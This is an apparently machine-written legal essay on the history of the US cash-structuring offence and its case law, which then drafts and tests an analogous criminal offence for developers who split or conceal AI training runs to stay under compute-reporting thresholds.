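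One judge agreed with the result but had a reservation about 13 November, when Anzalone bought three cheques, one at one branch and two from different tellers at another. The judge thought the bank already had to report the day's total, so Anzalone could have been trying to hide a reportable transaction, whereas spreading the later cheques over several days had only prevented a reporting duty from arising. The other judges did not adopt this distinction, but it resembles the one in export law between making a false declaration and redesigning a chip.

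Other courts allowed such prosecutions. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Atlanta did so in the case of a man who had used several names, some of them false, to buy about 21 cashier's cheques with roughly $185,200. A U.S. Department of Justice list shows at least four appeals courts on each side, so whether splitting transactions was a crime depended on where the customer banked.

### The 1986 offence

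Congress settled the question in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which added section 5324 to title 31 of the federal code. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids three things if a person does them for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement:

- causing or attempting to cause a bank not to file a required report
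- causing or attempting to cause a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement
- structuring a transaction, helping someone else to do so, or attempting either.

A Treasury regulation defines "structure", which the statute leaves undefined. A person structures by conducting or attempting one or more cash transactions for the purpose of evading the report, regardless of the amount, the manner, or the number of institutions or days involved. The person may act alone, with others or on someone else's behalf. The total need not exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day.

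This definition covers almost any way of handling cash, so whether the conduct is criminal depends on its purpose. In 1986 a Senate committee gave the example of someone who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cheques at different banks. That person is liable only if the aim is to prevent a report. Splitting $2,000 into four sums of $500 is not an offence, because the full $2,000 would not have required a report.

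A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the accused structured transactions, knew that the bank was legally required to report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), takes these elements from a 2005 appeals court decision.

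To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors do not have to prove where the money came from. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a man who made transactions of $5,000 to nearly $10,000 at different branches over several weeks. The jury convicted him for two transactions on a single day, although prosecutors did not allege that the cash came from crime.

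Structuring lawful money can still conceal serious wrongdoing. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty in 2015 to structuring withdrawals from his own accounts. He had used the cash for secret payments relating to sexual abuse that had occurred decades earlier and was too old to prosecute. He received a 15-month sentence.

The maximum penalty for structuring is five years in prison and a fine, normally up to $250,000 for an individual. Both maximums double if the accused structured transactions while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The government can also confiscate the money involved.

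### Three deposits of $4,000

The rule for aggregating cash transactions is separate from the crime of structuring and applies whatever the customer's purpose. Since 1987 the Treasury has required a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank adds up deposits and withdrawals separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal do not count as $12,000.

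Suppose a customer deposits $12,000 in three parts of $4,000.

| Where and when | Customer's reason | Must the bank file a cash report? | Has the customer structured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, one day | Cash arrived in three batches | Yes, if it knows all three are for one person | No |
| One bank, one day, three branches | To avoid a report | Yes, if it knows all three are for one person | Yes |
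| One bank, three days | Shop banks each day's takings | No | No |
| One bank, three days | To avoid a report | No | Yes |
| Three banks, one day | To avoid a report | No | Yes |

In the second row, the customer is guilty even if the bank adds up the deposits and files the report, because the offence does not depend on success. In the last two rows, only the structuring offence can apply, because no bank receives more than $4,000 in a day. The two customers who use one bank over three days would have identical bank records, although only one of them commits the offence, so an investigator would need other evidence of purpose, such as what the customer said to a teller or whether the customer reduced a deposit after hearing about the report.

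A bank also challenged aggregation in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). It had failed to report withdrawals by a customer who cashed several cheques at a time, each for less than $10,000. The bank cited *Anzalone* and argued that the law gave it no fair warning. The First Circuit upheld its convictions, reasoning that cash a teller hands over in one visit is naturally one withdrawal. The court also let the jury add together what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew.

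Bank staff still find the rule confusing, according to GAO. Some banks collect the details of anyone who brings in $500 or more in cash, in case later transactions take the day's total past the $10,000 limit, while others wait until a single transaction exceeds that limit. One large bank has had totals that involved more than 750 people or businesses. Investigators said that reports of such totals can combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace.

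Banks must also file a suspicious activity report if they suspect a customer of structuring. They reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Customers sometimes prompt such a report by accident. When a teller mentions the form required for a large deposit, some who dislike giving personal details ask to deposit less, which can look like structuring.

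### Ratzlaf and knowledge of the law

The 1986 Act did not make clear whether the accused had to know that structuring was illegal, as well as intend to evade the report. Section 5324 required only the purpose to evade, but the penalties were in another section, which punished only a person "willfully violating" the rules. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the question in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994).

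Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from playing blackjack. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash and learnt that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It could accept a cashier's cheque without a report, so it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. The banks told him that they also had to report large cash transactions. He then bought cheques for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt. The trial judge told the jury that it did not matter whether Ratzlaf knew that splitting the purchases was unlawful, and the jury convicted him.

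The Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that anyone who structures already intends to evade the reporting requirement, so "willfully" would add nothing unless it meant knowing that the conduct was illegal. She noted that appeals courts had required a purpose to disobey the law for other offences under the same penalty section, and reasoned that the word should have the same meaning for each offence. She would resolve any remaining doubt in favour of the accused.

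The government replied that nobody structures innocently. Ginsburg gave the example of a shop owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks cash reports make a tax audit more likely. The government had conceded at the hearing that she could face prosecution. Other people might split deposits because they fear burglars or want to hide savings from a former spouse. People also lawfully stay below other legal limits. In 1873 the Court said that a person could write two $10 cheques to avoid a stamp duty on cheques of $20 or more.

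Justice Blackmun's dissent relied on the general rule that ignorance of the law is no defence. He thought "willfully" was not redundant, because the same penalty section covered several other offences, some of which did not define their own mental element. Nine other appeals courts had agreed with the one that upheld Ratzlaf's conviction. The Senate committee that considered the Act had also described the intent to prevent a report as enough. Blackmun rejected the comparison with tax, arguing that tax law has many thresholds and expects people to plan around them, whereas someone who evades a cash report deprives the government of all the information the report was meant to provide.

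Blackmun had the better evidence of what Congress wanted, though the shop owner's case remained a problem for his reading. He doubted that the law would apply to someone with legitimate business reasons for making frequent deposits, but her reason was to avoid the reports. The majority was also right to worry about notice. In 1988 the Treasury proposed that banks tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, but it withdrew the proposal the following year, so a customer could learn of the $10,000 report from a teller without hearing that avoiding it was a crime.

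Blackmun predicted that proving knowledge of illegality would be difficult or impossible in most cases. The majority replied that juries could infer that knowledge from the way people behaved. On 23 September 1994, eight months after the decision, Congress gave section 5324 its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to prove that the accused knew of the bank's reporting duty and meant to evade it. They no longer have to prove that the accused knew structuring was a crime, so the shop owner in Ginsburg's example could now go to prison.

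### Seizures from lawful businesses

In practice, people like the shop owner were more likely to lose their money than to go to prison. Federal agents can seize money involved in structuring if a judge finds probable cause for a warrant. The government can then keep the money through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit over the property that requires no criminal charge. The government only has to show that a violation was more likely than not.

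From fiscal year 2012 to 2015, Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators seized $130.6 million in this way in 649 investigations, according to TIGTA. Some of the money belonged to Randy Sowers, a Maryland dairy farmer who sold milk at farmers' markets. The IRS took about $63,000 from his bank account in 2012 and kept $29,500 in a settlement. The government returned the $29,500 four years later.

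The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 civil seizure investigations from fiscal 2012 to 2014 and excluded five that did not fit. They could determine the source of the money in 278 cases. In 252 of these, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it in one. Most of these owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 a case.

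Some of these owners may have been dishonest despite the lack of evidence. The auditors thought many of the deposit patterns were striking and might indicate tax avoidance, but the IRS generally did not refer the cases for a tax audit, the obvious way to find out.

The investigators' methods made mistakes more likely. They justified seizures mainly by the pattern of transactions, and usually interviewed the owner only afterwards. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered it. Only five of the 229 interviews included a statement of the person's rights, such as the right to remain silent. In 37 investigations the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute in return for settling the forfeiture case.

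Investigators and prosecutors had reasons to prefer such cases. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures that ended in a negotiated settlement and freed staff for other work. State and local agencies that helped with a case could receive up to 80% of the proceeds. Few owners contested the seizures. Only one of the 252 took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

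Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes the reply of Richard Weber, the head of IRS criminal investigation, that his staff had never broken the structuring laws and that those laws do not distinguish between legal and illegal money. He was right about the statute, but the statute was a large part of the problem, because Congress wrote it to catch money launderers without requiring any connection with laundering. Agents could therefore meet the legal test without finding one.

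The IRS changed its policy on 17 October 2014, shortly before *The New York Times* reported on the seizures. It would no longer seize money from lawful sources for structuring alone unless a senior official approved the case as exceptional. Civil seizure investigations fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in 2015. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. In 2016 the IRS began writing to owners who had lost money since October 2009 to invite them to ask for it back. It sent about 1,861 letters and had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit.

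Congress put limits on IRS seizures into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to hide another crime. It must try to notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner then asks for a hearing in time, the IRS must return the money unless a court holds the hearing within 30 days and finds probable cause. The Act does not bind other agencies. It also left section 5324 unchanged, so prosecutors can still charge someone who structures lawful money.

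### A threshold that never rose

Inflation has made the reporting requirement and the structuring offence much broader since 1972. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. At 3% inflation a year since then, it would be worth about $80,000 in 2026. Someone who splits $12,000 today is handling the equivalent of roughly $1,500 in 1972, far below the reporting threshold at the time.

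Banks and other businesses filed 20.9 million reports in fiscal 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. FinCEN's figures imply that each report costs about $3.40, or some $71 million a year in total. Banks and credit unions that disputed this estimated $10 to $81 per report, which would put the annual total between $209 million and $1.7 billion.

Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed between fiscal 2014 and 2023. This is an imperfect measure of use, because an investigator can read a summary without opening the report, or download thousands of reports and read none. It also leaves out agencies' internal systems. GAO included most of those systems in its count for 2023 and found that agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports that year.

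The agencies nevertheless value the reports. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions, and 76% thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. However, about 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently from suspicious activity reports. The IRS points out that in nearly 67% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025, the main subject had associated cash reports. Anyone who runs a busy cash business is likely to have such reports, so this figure supports the threshold less than it seems to. According to GAO, only about 35 IRS cases a year between 2020 and 2022 began with a cash report.

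Raising the threshold from $10,000 to $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%, to about 7.3 million, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90%. Homeland Security investigators objected that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what it was. They may be right, since people have had half a century to become familiar with the $10,000 limit.

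In March 2025 Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, H.R. 1799. It would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000, according to America's Credit Unions (2025), a trade group that supports it. According to congress.wiki's summary, agencies would adjust the new amount for inflation every five years. The American Bankers Association also wants a threshold of at least $30,000. Republican senators proposed the same figure in October 2025 in the STREAMLINE Act. Both bills, like the pending AI bills, will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends.

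The Treasury could also raise the threshold itself by amending its regulation. A 2020 law required it to review the threshold and report to Congress by January 2022, but it had not done so by July 2024. The threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering raising it and might take into account how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

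That same month, certain money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more under a temporary FinCEN order (Blankenship, 2026, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*). Section 5324 also covers evasion of such orders. A customer who split $2,700 into three payments of $900 to avoid the report would therefore be structuring, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the customer knew about the special order, not just the ordinary $10,000 rule.

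## Drafting an anti-structuring offence for AI training

A workable anti-structuring offence for AI training has to distinguish hiding a large training run from carrying out a small one. If a legislature copied the structuring offence in section 5324 almost word for word, replacing cash with compute, it might criminalise training a smaller model to stay below the limit, because the Treasury defines "structure" so broadly.

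The following draft tries to do so, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and the same five-year maximum sentence as structuring:

1. A developer must notify a federal agency before a model's training compute passes 10^26 operations, and must let the agency test the model before releasing or using it.
2. The total includes every operation that contributed to the model's weights, if the developer or a company under common control with it performed the operation. If the model learnt from another model that either of them trained, the total also includes the teacher's own training compute, but not that of the teacher's teachers. This applies only if the teacher's outputs made up more than a tenth of the data in some stage of training.
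3. A person who knows of the duty in clause 1 commits a crime by wilfully dividing the training of one model, carrying out part of it in someone else's name, or concealing a teacher model. The person's purpose must be to keep a notice from the agency, and the notice must be one that the law would require if a single developer had done all the work openly.
4. Using less compute is not an offence, whatever the reason.
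5. A person who helps is guilty only if they know of the purpose in clause 3 and intend to further it.

### The duty and the prohibited acts

Clause 1 uses the compute figure only as a first filter, as the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends. The test then shows whether the model is dangerous. A light duty also makes the offence fairer than a flat ban would, because a developer with an innocent reason for an unusual arrangement can remove suspicion by filing a notice.

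The statute needs its own counting rule because the industry has no agreed one. According to the same article, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, not fine-tuning or earlier tests. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning might honestly describe its model as below the threshold, but its total under clause 2 would be 1.1 × 10^26.

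Clause 2 also deals with distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that existing rules do not clearly cover a student model whose teacher is below the threshold. Under the draft, if a company trained a teacher with 8 × 10^25 operations and a student with 3 × 10^25, the student's total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The draft measures the teacher's share of the training data separately at each stage, because a thousand worked examples may be a tiny part of a model's total training data but all of its fine-tuning data. It counts only the immediate teacher because otherwise a company that trained each model on the previous one's outputs would eventually pass any threshold.

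Unlike the customer in *Anzalone*, who had no duty to report, an AI developer would both do the splitting and have to report. Much of what a structuring offence covers in banking would therefore already be a breach of clause 1, and lying to the agency about it would be a crime under the general law on false statements. Clause 3 matters most when an arrangement prevents the duty from arising, and when a civil fine would not deter the people responsible.

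### Why a law may need both rules

Clause 2 is an aggregation rule, which requires no evidence of motive. If a parent company has three subsidiaries and each does 4 × 10^25 operations on the same model, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, whether or not anyone at the company knew about the threshold. To enforce the rule, the agency needs only the company register and the three subsidiaries' logs.

The aggregation rule in clause 2 applies only to work done under common control. Suppose a founder's company trains the first half of a model, and a company owned by the founder's brother finishes it. Neither controls the other, so clause 2 does not add their work together. Congress could extend the rule to everyone who contributed to a model, but that would also cover an independent start-up that improves a published model. The purpose offence in clause 3 covers the brothers if they divided the work to avoid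 the notice, but does not cover the start-up.

A purpose offence needs an aggregation rule alongside it. Without one, a company that divided its training among subsidiaries for tax reasons would commit no crime and owe no notice, so the agency would not learn of a model well above the threshold. Prosecutors would also have to prove motive even when adding up the compute would settle the case. The aggregation rule should carry civil penalties, which suit careless counting, and clause 3 should carry the prison term.

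### The mental element

Clause 3 requires the accused to know of the notification duty, to act for the purpose of keeping the notice from the agency, and to know that doing so is unlawful. Congress removed the last requirement from the cash offence after *Ratzlaf*, but the case for keeping it is stronger here. A shopkeeper may well not know that splitting deposits is a crime, whereas companies that can afford 10^26 operations have lawyers, so prosecutors should usually be able to prove that their executives knew the law. Engineers who carried out one part of a run without knowing the law would not be guilty.

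The main disadvantage is that an executive could rely on a legal opinion that a doubtful arrangement is lawful. The agency could reduce this problem by answering questions before training begins, as the Federal Trade Commission's staff do for companies unsure whether they must report a merger. An executive who chose a private opinion instead of asking the agency would be less convincing in court.

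Mixed motives are harder. A company may divide a run because electricity is scarce and also be pleased that each part looks small. Congress could direct juries to ask whether the developer would have divided the work the same way without the notification rule. If so, the division would not be criminal, although the developer would still have to file the notice. This test is hypothetical, but budgets, site surveys and board papers from before the run should provide better evidence than a shopkeeper's memory of why she went to the bank on a particular day.

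### Liability for those who help

The general federal law on aiding a crime would apply even without clause 5. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a helper is guilty only if they intended to facilitate the crime and knew what it involved early enough to walk away. Clause 5 follows that standard, and stating it in the statute would reassure people whose ordinary work contributes to large training runs.

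A cloud company is not guilty merely because it rented out chips for one of three linked runs. A sales manager who learns that a customer wants to hide a single large run, and sets up three accounts to help, is guilty. A lawyer who creates shell companies for that purpose is also guilty, but one who advises a client how much compute it may lawfully use is not. An engineer who continues training from a colleague's weights usually knows that the runs are connected, but may not know why the company separated them.

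### Four test cases

Clause 3 as drafted is a wilfulness test. Removing the word "wilfully" would make it a purpose test, so the accused would not need to know that the arrangement is illegal. Under strict liability, a developer would be guilty if the total under clause 2 exceeded 10^26 and it filed no notice, regardless of what it knew or intended.

#### Splitting one run among three affiliates

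The parent company has each affiliate do 4 × 10^25 operations, passing the weights from one to the next, so that no affiliate reaches the threshold. Under the purpose test, the parent is guilty if prosecutors can prove that it split the training for that reason. Under the wilfulness test, they must also prove that it knew the arrangement was unlawful, and instructions to hide the transfer of weights would be strong evidence of this. Under strict liability, they need only prove the total number of operations. If the parent had told the agency about the whole project in time, it would be innocent under all three tests.

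#### Stopping at 9 × 10^25 because of the limit

The company wrote plainly in its emails that it stopped to avoid the notice. It is not guilty under the draft, because it did not divide or conceal anything, and clause 4 protects anyone who uses less compute. It would not be guilty under strict liability either, since the total never passed 10^26. But a purpose offence that lacked clause 4 and simply banned "structuring", as section 5324 does, could be harsher than strict liability, because the company might be convicted on its emails.

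The model may still be dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos quote legal scholar Sandra Wachter's objection that a threshold gives companies a reason to get below it without necessarily making their models safer. That is a good reason to lower the threshold or add a capability test, but it does not justify prosecuting a company for staying within the limit, just as Nvidia did not deserve prosecution for the A800. If the company later resumes training, clause 2 adds the new training to the old, and the company must file a notice before the total passes 10^26.

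#### Distilling a model to cut serving costs

Suppose a company has notified the agency of a 400-billion-parameter teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. It then uses 2 × 10^24 operations to generate outputs from the teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train a 40-billion-parameter student on them. Running the student instead of the teacher saves about 7.2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the savings match the 7 × 10^24 operations used to produce the student after about 9.7 trillion tokens. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in about ten days. These savings give the company a strong commercial reason to train the student. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the compute used to run a popular model can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

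The company is not guilty under either the purpose or the wilfulness test. It must still give notice of the student model, because the student's total under clause 2 includes the teacher's compute and is therefore above 2 × 10^26. If the company forgets to give notice, it faces a civil penalty under the draft, whereas under strict liability it would have committed a crime.

#### Training across sites for lack of power

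A company wants to do a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 60 days. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, the company needs about 72,000 H100s and roughly 100 megawatts, including cooling. No single site has more than 35 megawatts to spare, so the company splits the run across three. If it files a notice for the whole run, it is innocent under every test. If each site's manager counts only local operations and nobody adds them up, the company is guilty only under strict liability.

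| Case | Notice due under clause 2? | Purpose test | Wilfulness test | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three affiliates, to avoid the notice | Yes | Guilty | Guilty if it knew this was illegal | Guilty |
| Stops at 9 × 10^25 | No | Not guilty, because of clause 4 | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Distils its own model to save money | Yes | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if it filed no notice |
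| Three sites, for lack of power | Yes | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if it filed no notice |

Strict liability treats a forgotten form in the last two cases the same as the deliberate scheme in the first, which is hard to justify when the penalty is prison. The purpose and wilfulness tests give different results only in the first case, where the wilfulness test would mostly help employees and small subsidiaries who did as they were told.

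### Who would report a developer?

The offence of structuring cash deposits works partly because a bank sees each deposit and has to report large or suspicious ones. If a developer owns its data centre, no third party is in a comparable position to see and report its training runs.

For rented chips, cloud companies could do the reporting that banks do for cash. Seferis and Fist propose reports on large jobs, which could use customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. They think some cloud companies might exchange this information before any law requires it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a more limited version, which would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by those customers only.

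Cloud companies would have to ask who controls each customer and, as banks do for cash reports, on whose behalf the customer is acting. Otherwise, three affiliates would look like three separate customers. Every cloud company would also have to use the same identifiers, or nobody could connect jobs at different companies. Cloud companies would need legal protection for honest reports, as banks have when they report a suspicion. The law also forbids banks to warn the customer about such a report.

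None of this helps when a company trains on its own chips. The best substitute is probably the chip seller, which knows how many chips it delivered and to whom. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit training by FLOP thresholds, and enforce the limits by tracking AI chips and verifying their use. Verifying use is essential because delivery records can show that a company was able to cross the threshold, but not whether it did. The owner of 100,000 H100s, for example, could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

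Independent auditors could also check compute records if Congress added them to the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act. The House text already forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. However, the audit applies only to companies that have begun to train a model above the threshold, so a company that hid every large run would never have to hire an auditor. Congress could close this gap by requiring audits of anyone who owns more than a set amount of computing capacity, regardless of what they say they have trained.

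Until built-in hardware can verify how chips are used or auditors can inspect them, the offence would be much easier to enforce against companies that rent chips than against companies that own them. When a company owns its chips, its employees would often be the only witnesses, so protecting and rewarding whistleblowers may matter more than the exact wording of clause 3.

### Innocent reasons and weaker models

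Split training runs are much weaker evidence of a crime than split cash deposits, because developers have many ordinary reasons to split training. They run short of power, rent whatever chips are available, restart after faults and let separate teams improve the same model. People have few ordinary reasons to split cash, though Ginsburg's examples in *Ratzlaf* show that there are some.

This supports requiring proof of purpose, as clause 3 does. An innocent developer can also show good faith easily, by reporting the total however it divides its training. A customer who splits cash cannot do this so easily, because the bank files the report. A company's failure to file a notice should therefore raise much more suspicion than its use of three sites.

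The other difference is that dividing a training run may produce a weaker model, whereas someone who splits $12,000 still has $12,000 at the end. If division wastes a fifth of the compute, a divided run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is equivalent to an ordinary run of only 9.6 × 10^25. A company might then commit a crime by training a model no more capable than one it could lawfully have trained without telling anybody.

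How much model quality a developer loses by splitting a training run depends on how it divides the work. Seferis and Fist note that when runs follow one another, the technical details stay almost the same and only the logistics change. The final model should then be about as good as if the developer had trained it in one run, so the practice closely resembles structuring cash deposits. The effect of training in parallel is less certain. In the experiments they cite, models of up to about a billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but those experiments used only four servers with eight chips each, so they are poor evidence about frontier runs.

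A loss of quality also matters less if the duty is only to notify and submit to a test, because the test would show that the model was weak and the developer could continue. Under a flat ban, the developer would have no chance to show this, and the difference between cash and compute would be a serious objection to the offence.

### Disregarding the device, as in merger law

US merger law addresses splitting without creating a separate crime. Companies must notify the government before completing mergers above a dollar threshold, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000 and linked to economic growth. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule, officials disregard any transaction or other device meant to avoid this duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

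The rule gives the example of two companies planning a joint venture. One sets up an almost empty subsidiary and sells half of it to the other for a trivial sum. Both companies put in substantial capital only after the sale. Each step might not require notification on its own, but officials look at the whole venture. A company that fails to make a required filing is liable for a civil penalty of more than $50,000 a day.

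This rule would handle the first two test cases well if applied to training. Disregarding the three affiliates leaves one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the parent must notify the agency. The company that stopped early would still have nothing to report if that decision were disregarded, because in substance it did only 9 × 10^25 operations. The rule therefore distinguishes splitting a run from stopping one early, even when both have the same motive. A distilled student is harder because the company really did train a small model, and only a counting rule like the one in clause 2 can treat it as a large one.

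The merger rule's penalties would be too low. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs about $282 million at recent rental prices, while a year of penalties at $50,000 a day comes to about $18 million, or 6% of the run's cost. With a daily maximum nearer the FRONTIER Act's $1 million, a disregard rule might achieve most of what an anti-structuring law would without sending anyone to prison. Congress could then limit the criminal offence to people who also conceal or lie.

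### "Substantially similar" models

The 1986 package that created the structuring offence also included the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. Chemists had been altering banned drugs slightly so that the new molecules were not on the government's list. The Act treats such a substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption and meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two most restricted categories. Its effect on the body must also be substantially similar or greater, or the seller must claim or intend that it is.

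Stephen McFadden sold stimulants known as bath salts to a video shop in Virginia. He labelled them as not for human consumption, but compared them to cocaine and methamphetamine when talking to customers. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove what he knew about the drugs. They could show that he knew the substance was illegal under the federal drug laws, even if he did not know which substance it was. Or they could show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know that the law covered it. McFadden also argued that the Analogue Act was too vague, but the Court replied that a knowledge requirement helps reduce vagueness.

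Federal appeals courts have upheld the Act, but in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal trial court in Colorado held the "substantially similar" test too vague as applied to one compound, after scientists had disagreed about whether the compound's structure was similar enough.

California considered a comparable test for AI but dropped it from the final bill. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 that covered any model trained with enough compute to make it likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a test would have kept up with better algorithms and covered many distilled models. But Pistillo and Villalobos note that no known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. A court would therefore have had to compare the accused's model with one that was not known to exist.

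The comparison with drugs is weak in other ways. Chemists can compare the structures of two molecules, but two models can behave alike even if their weights have nothing in common. A seller of disguised stimulants also has few lawful reasons to want a similar effect, whereas every company that distils a model wants the student to resemble its teacher. If a legislature used this approach, it should specify the reference model, the capabilities and the tests. Following *McFadden*, it should also require proof that the developer knew the results. The similarity test would be safer as a reason to order an evaluation than as an element of a crime.

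### The word "circumvent" in the Ban Act

As Sanders and Casar summarise it, the circumvention clause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has neither clause 3's list of acts nor clause 4's exclusion. Courts try to give each word in a statute some effect, so "circumvent" must cover some conduct that "violate" does not, but the summary does not make clear how much.

With the pause threshold of 10^25, the test cases give these results:

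- Three affiliates that each perform 4 × 10^24 operations on one model would be circumventing the pause on any sensible reading.
- A company that stops at 9 × 10^24 to avoid the pause might be, if avoiding a limit is enough.
- A company that responds to the pause by distilling its existing models might be too, because it would be improving its products while the law was meant to hold development back.
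- A company that uses several sites for a run above 10^25 simply violates the pause, so "circumvent" adds nothing.

The mental element is also uncertain. The word "circumvention" suggests that the offence requires purpose. But if the recklessness standard that Reason reports also applies to circumvention, a company that distils a model only to save money could be prosecuted if it knew that a court might call this circumvention.

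The meaning of "circumvent" is also unclear for the ban on superintelligence, which depends on capabilities rather than compute. A developer might train a model to hide an ability, or build several weaker models that together can do what the law forbids a single model to do. The summary does not say whether either would count, or whether moving a project abroad would. The clause covers "pauses and prohibitions", which may not include the later duty to submit plans to the new department. If that duty is excluded, a company that evaded the permanent licensing system would not violate the clause.

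Congress has used the word "circumvent" more carefully before. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to circumvent certain technical locks on copyrighted works, and defines this with verbs such as "decrypt", "bypass" and "deactivate". Its criminal penalties apply only to those who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The definition also includes "avoid", but this means avoiding a particular lock that the copyright owner installed, and a compute threshold has no such lock.

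A better definition would limit circumvention of the pause to concealing prohibited training from the department, or dividing it among people or companies so that no part appears to be prohibited. It should require that purpose and expressly exclude using less compute. The maximum sentence is 20 years, four times the basic maximum for structuring cash, so the case for such precision is stronger than it was for the cash offence in 1986.

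### Safeguards from the cash cases

An AI agency might be tempted to respond to a flag from a cloud monitoring system as tax investigators responded to a pattern of deposits, by seizing first and asking for an explanation afterwards. A mistake would cost far more, because a cluster of 30,000 H100s rents for about $2.4 million a day at recent prices, and a developer that lost access mid-run might also lose its customers.

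The statute should therefore bar the agency from seizing chips or model weights because of a compute pattern alone. Unless danger is imminent, officials should first describe the suspected link between the runs and give the developer perhaps 14 days to explain it. They should be required to record why they rejected any plausible explanation. If they seize anything, the developer should be able to get a court hearing within 30 days, as owners of structured cash now can when the IRS seizes it. An order to preserve logs and copies of the weights would often protect the evidence without stopping the developer's work.

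The closest equivalent to the 2019 limits on IRS seizures would allow seizure only if the developer had also lied to the agency, hidden a model that failed its test, or used the model in another crime. A developer that had only failed to file would face civil penalties and an order to submit the model for testing.

Developers should also be able to correct a mistake. If a company adds up its runs late and reports the true total before it learns of an investigation, the statute could bar prosecution for failing to report earlier, unless the company had falsified its records. This would give companies a reason to check their figures and help the agency find models it did not know about.

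A senior Justice Department official should approve each prosecution, since the conduct can look like ordinary engineering. Fines and seized property should go to the general Treasury, so that neither the agency nor its partners profit from a case. Prosecutors should also be barred from offering leniency in exchange for a developer's chips or weights. A large developer can afford to refuse such an offer and go to court, but a start-up that has rented its chips for three months may have to accept it.

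## Who may change the figure, and when the change binds

When better algorithms make the threshold out of date, an offence of hiding or splitting training runs does not help, and somebody has to change the figure. If the law has only civil penalties, an agency can do this by regulation, and a developer that misses the change risks a fine. Changing the figure is harder when it defines a crime, because people must have fair notice of the change. The US Constitution also forbids *ex post facto* laws, which include laws that punish an act that was innocent at the time. Only Congress can create federal crimes, so it may not leave the whole definition to an official.

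### How much of a crime Congress may leave to an official

Congress has long let agencies supply the details of criminal rules. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), shepherds had grazed sheep in a California forest reserve without the permit that the Secretary of Agriculture's regulations required. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the prosecution. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), the Court's main reasons were that Congress itself had fixed the punishment and that the Secretary could make rules only about using the forests and preserving them from destruction.

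Since 1928 the general test has been whether Congress gave the official an "intelligible principle" to follow, which in practice means enough guidance for a court to tell whether the official has obeyed Congress. The Supreme Court has accepted very loose guidance, such as an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices.

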